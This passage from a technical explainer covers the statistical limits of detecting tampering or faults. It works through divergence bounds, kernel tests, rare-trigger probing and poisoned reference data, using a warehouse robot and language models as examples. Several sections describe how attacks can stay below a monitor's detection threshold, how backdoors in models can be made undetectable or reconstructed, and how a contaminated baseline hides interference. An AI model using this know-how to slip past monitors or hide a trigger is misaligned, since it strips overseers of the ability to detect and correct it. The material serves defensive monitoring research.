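The divergence d(α, β) cannot exceed D(P‖Q), the divergence between the full records, because computing an alarm from the records cannot add evidence. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that D(P‖Q) equals d(α, β) plus a nonnegative remainder, the average evidence left in the records once we know whether there was an alarm. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at 10 failures in 50 deliveries treats 10 and 30 failures alike, although 30 are much stronger evidence.

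If operators want both error probabilities to be 5 percent, they need:

d = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) = 0.9 ln 19 ≈ 2.65 nats

If episodes are independent and each provides 0.01 nats, the monitor needs at least 265 of them. Swapping P and Q gives a second limit, which also requires 2.65 nats when the two error probabilities are equal. In that case, the smaller of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) determines the minimum number of episodes.

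Most tests need more than the minimum. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and equal divergence in both directions. The last column is for the best test that uses a fixed number of records to detect a shift in the mean of a bell curve.

| Total evidence, in nats | Highest power the limit allows | Power for a shifted bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 56% | 41% |
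| 2.65 | 95% | 74% |
| 5.41 | 99.7% | 95% |

For the bell curve, keeping both error rates at 5 percent therefore takes 541 episodes rather than 265. A test that stops as soon as it has enough evidence can need fewer episodes on average. For such tests, the average number of observations multiplied by the divergence per observation must still be at least d (*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, 2025). Abraham Wald's sequential test, which adds up evidence until the total crosses an upper or lower boundary, would need only slightly more than 265 episodes on average.

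A simpler but looser formula is that α + β is at least ½e^(−K), where K is the total divergence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to evaluations in which people compare the answers of two AI models. If people prefer the better model 55 percent of the time, each comparison adds about 0.005 nats to K. To keep α and β at 5 percent each, the simpler formula requires at least 322 comparisons, and the formula with d requires about 530. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor of ½ to 0.69, which raises the simpler formula's minimum to about 390.

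### When the two distributions are the same

If P and Q are identical, d must be zero, so 1 − β = α. The power then equals the false-alarm rate, and the monitor does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. The mirrored camera described earlier was such a case, because the robot's starting positions changed in a way that exactly hid the fault. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, showed in simulated control tasks that deliberate interference can come close to this limit.

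Detectors with a perfect model of the plant face the same limit. As Marelli and colleagues point out, if an attack leaves the statistics of a system's output unchanged, no method that relies on those statistics can detect it. A good model describes P, which helps the monitor use all the available evidence, but it adds no evidence about what is happening now.

The best response to an undetectable change is to record another source of data. Adding a source cannot reduce the divergence between the full records, and it may raise it from zero. If the robot's false position readings look perfectly normal but a ceiling camera provides 0.05 nats of divergence per episode, the minimum for detection is 53 episodes. A secret watermark in the commands can have a similar effect. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough and that the hardware and the wider system may also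 need protection.

### How much harm can go unnoticed?

A change that leaves little evidence can do only limited harm to anything the monitor records. Take any score between 0 and 1 that the monitor could calculate. If a change moves the score's average from u to v, the divergence must be at least 2(u − v)², a standard inequality that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* also derives from its exact relation. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per episode, the average can move by at most 0.07. The exact calculation for the robot's failed deliveries gives a tighter limit, where the failure rate can rise from 10 percent to at most about 14.5 percent.

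Small harms can still add up. If the total evidence over a run stays below 2.65 nats, the change could cause about 23 extra failures in 1,000 deliveries, or about 220 in 100,000. The number of undetected extra failures grows roughly with the square root of the run's length, so the total rises even though the rate per delivery falls.

These limits apply only to harm that appears in the records. If the robot scrapes the shelves while its sensors record a normal trip, the divergence may be zero no matter how bad the damage is. Operators can leave less harm unrecorded by logging the outcomes they care about most, such as damaged boxes.

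### The price of assuming little

The evidence limit is the best a tester could do with full knowledge of P and Q. A model-free monitor usually has to look for many possible changes at once, and making it more sensitive to one kind makes it less sensitive to another. *Nonparametric tests of the causal null with non-discrete exposures* (2020) presents a test of whether a treatment's effect varies with the dose. The test can detect very small differences but may miss an effect confined to a narrow range of doses. In the warehouse, a similar test might detect that all boxes take slightly longer but miss a long delay affecting only boxes between 19 and 20 kilograms.

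The problem gets worse as the number of readings per record grows. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) calculates how many records a test needs to detect every smooth difference of a given size. For distributions whose densities have a bounded slope, halving the size of the difference multiplies the required number of records by 2^((4+d)/2), where d is the number of readings per record. This factor is about 6 for one reading, 128 for ten and 4,096 for twenty. If the tester knows which difference to look for, the factor is 4 for any number of readings.

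A test can miss a change because most possible combinations of readings never occur in the data. Suppose each record has 20 independent readings spread evenly between 0 and 1. All 20 fall between 0.25 and 0.75 in only about one record in a million, so 10,000 records have a 1 percent chance of including one such case. If a change only rearranges the readings within that region, a sample of 10,000 records will almost certainly contain none that the change affects.

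### Kernel tests with many readings

Model Equality Testing compares language models using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a *kernel* test, which compares records by their similarity. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) found that kernel tests lost power as the number of readings per record grew while the KL divergence stayed fixed, for instance when one reading shifted and the added readings did not change. Some researchers had believed that kernel tests worked well however many readings each record had. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues argued that earlier experiments were not a fair comparison because they often shifted every reading, so each added reading also added evidence.

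Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived a formula for the power when an average shifts. Suppose a monitor has 200 records from before a change and 200 from after it, and the readings are independent with equal variances. One reading has shifted by half a standard deviation, which provides 0.125 nats per record. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the formula gives the kernel test a power of:

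- 95 percent with 10 readings per record
- 54 percent with 100
- 14 percent with 1,000
- 7 percent with 10,000

A test that examined only the shifted reading would have a power above 99.9 percent in every case.

Other tests share this weakness. Ramdas and colleagues prove that when there are many readings with equal variances and their averages shift in an unknown direction, no test has better worst-case power than the kernel test. The kernel test is also as powerful as tests designed only for shifts in the average, and it can detect other changes. For small shifts, the required number of records grows with the square root of the number of readings, so 100 times as many readings require about ten times as many records. The requirement grows much faster for arbitrary smooth differences.

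Later work offers two ways to reduce the loss. The first works when readings depend on one another, as they often do. An image from the robot's camera may have a million pixels, but in an otherwise unchanging warehouse, the robot's position and direction determine nearly all of them. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proves that the power of a suitable kernel test then depends on the number of these underlying quantities rather than the number of pixels. The proof allows some noise in each pixel, but less as the number of pixels grows. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for tests that look for differences near a particular point. It also shows that testers don't need to know the number of underlying quantities in advance, because they can run a test for every possible number and split the allowed false-alarm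 rate among those tests.

The second is to learn which combinations of readings to compare. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) uses half the records to find a few combinations that best separate the two samples, then tests the other half using those combinations. The table shows the power with 250 records from each distribution and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Readings per record | Shift in averages: MMD | Shift in averages: learned test | Change in variances: MMD | Change in variances: learned test |
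|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 91% | 91% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 61% | 83% | 14% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 34% | 68% | 7% | 100% |

These changes suit the learned test because they are concentrated in the first few readings. The test can also find combinations of many readings, but Hu and Lin note that the difference between the samples must then be larger.

A model-based detector can avoid much of this loss because its model predicts each reading, so the monitor can examine just the prediction errors. But this works only if the engineers modelled the relevant quantity, and a detector that checks only the average error may miss a change in the errors' spread.

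### Behaviour that almost never appears

Suppose an altered model misbehaves on one input in a million. The probability that 100,000 randomly chosen probes include at least one such input is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

A tester would need about 3 million probes to have a 95 percent chance of detecting misbehaviour that affects one input in a million. If 100,000 probes find no misbehaviour, it could still affect as many as 30 inputs in a million, at the 95 percent confidence level.

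The evidence limit gives the same figure. Each probe adds only one millionth of a nat to D(P‖Q), so 100,000 probes add 0.1. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore miss the change with probability at least e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent. A model of correct behaviour doesn't help, because it can identify a strange answer only after someone sends the input that produces it.

Testers can improve their chances by narrowing the search. If they can limit it to 1 percent of all inputs and the rare inputs are all within it, the same 100,000 probes will almost certainly include one. Monitoring live use helps with accidental faults, since a service that answers ten million requests a day would receive a one-in-a-million input about ten times a day. It helps less with a deliberate trigger, which an intruder may not use until the attack.

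Inspecting the model's internals is not a complete solution either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from the classifier's answers or, for some simple kinds of network, even from its weights.

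Kaneko (2026) gives a partial reply in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker can install a backdoor only through the labels of the training data, the model must have learned the rule for recognising triggers during training. A defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. The result doesn't cover an attacker who alters the weights directly, and it doesn't help a defender who has yet to find a trigger, because the rule is reconstructed from known triggers.

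Some defences can work without finding the backdoor. A customer could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that this is much harder when the supplier also designs the procedure. They also propose adding random noise to each input to disrupt the tiny alterations that can trigger a backdoor. The customer must know roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless.

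### Interference in the reference data

All these calculations assume that P describes normal behaviour. Suppose an intruder raised the robot's failure rate from 10 to 20 percent before the operators collected their reference data. The monitor then treats 20 percent as normal and raises no alarm while the tampering continues. If someone later repairs the robot, a monitor that looks for changes in both directions may raise an alarm.

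Partial contamination of the reference data slows detection. If the intruder was active for a tenth of the reference period, the reference failure rate is 11 percent, and each later delivery under attack provides 0.034 nats of evidence instead of 0.044. It then takes about 134 deliveries, rather than 104, for the data to become 100 times more probable under the attack than under the reference rate. If the intruder was active for half the period, it takes about 510. A moving baseline can create the same problem after deployment by gradually including data affected by interference.

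More data from the same period do not help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong baseline more precise. Operators need a reference from elsewhere:

- **Other robots.** If one robot in a fleet of 50 behaves differently from the rest, the other 49 provide a comparison. This fails if the same software update altered all of them.
- **A trusted copy.** For a language model with published weights, the original can serve as the reference, as in Model Equality Testing.
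- **A fixed requirement.** A purchase contract might allow at most 12 percent of deliveries to fail. A test against that figure needs no reference period.

Model-based detectors have the same weakness if engineers fit the model to contaminated records. They avoid it if the equations come from a manufacturer's specification or basic physics, and quantities such as friction and mass also come from a clean source. Marelli and colleagues, for example, assume that the detector already has the distribution of readings under normal operation.

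### From an alarm to a cause

A monitor can provide strong evidence that something changed without identifying the cause. Suppose a worn wheel would raise the failure rate from 10 to 20 percent, and a certain kind of tampering would raise it to 21 percent. If each type of error is limited to 5 percent, detecting the worn wheel takes at least 73 deliveries. Distinguishing it from the tampering takes at least 8,700, because the records produced by the two causes differ by only about 0.0003 nats per delivery. If both causes produced identical records, no number of deliveries would be enough to distinguish them.

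In that case, operators can only judge by how common each cause is. If 49 out of 50 such declines come from worn parts and the rest from tampering, the probability of tampering is 2 percent before and after they examine the data. Marelli and colleagues note that an attack can be treated as a kind of fault, but that an attacker designs it to be hard to detect. An attacker may also imitate a common fault, so a close match to a worn wheel does not rule out tampering.

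A plant model can help narrow down the cause if different faults produce different prediction errors. But in the earlier water tank example, a single unexpected level could still come from the controller, the valve or the sensor. In evaluations of language models, the judge that scores the answers may have changed rather than the model.

Operators can separate more of the causes with evidence from outside the monitored data.

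| Evidence | What operators compare | What a mismatch shows | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software | A cryptographic fingerprint of the installed program and policy, against the one the manufacturer signed | The files have changed | Faults in the signed version, or changes to the surroundings, sensors or orders |
| Independent sensors | The robot's reported position, against a ceiling camera on a separate network | At least one of the two sources is wrong | Changes to the floor, the policy or the orders |
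| Controlled replay | The robot's recorded actions, against those of a trusted copy that receives the same inputs and random seed | The running policy differs from the copy, or the recording is wrong | Changes to the surroundings, or to the inputs before the robot recorded them |

Suppose deliveries have slowed and the signature matches. A trusted copy chooses the same actions when it receives the recorded inputs, so the policy is probably unchanged. But the ceiling camera shows the robot 40 centimetres from its reported position. If the camera is accurate, the fault lies in the robot's position data. An engineer can then clean and recalibrate the sensor, and check whether the readings change between the sensor and the controller. If they do, network and access logs may show whether an intruder or a faulty connection changed them.

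These checks also need protection. A compromised robot could report the correct fingerprint for software it is not running, so separate, trusted hardware should calculate the fingerprint. An intruder who can edit the recorded inputs and actions can make a replay match. A ceiling camera on the robot's own network may be vulnerable to the same attack as the robot's sensors.
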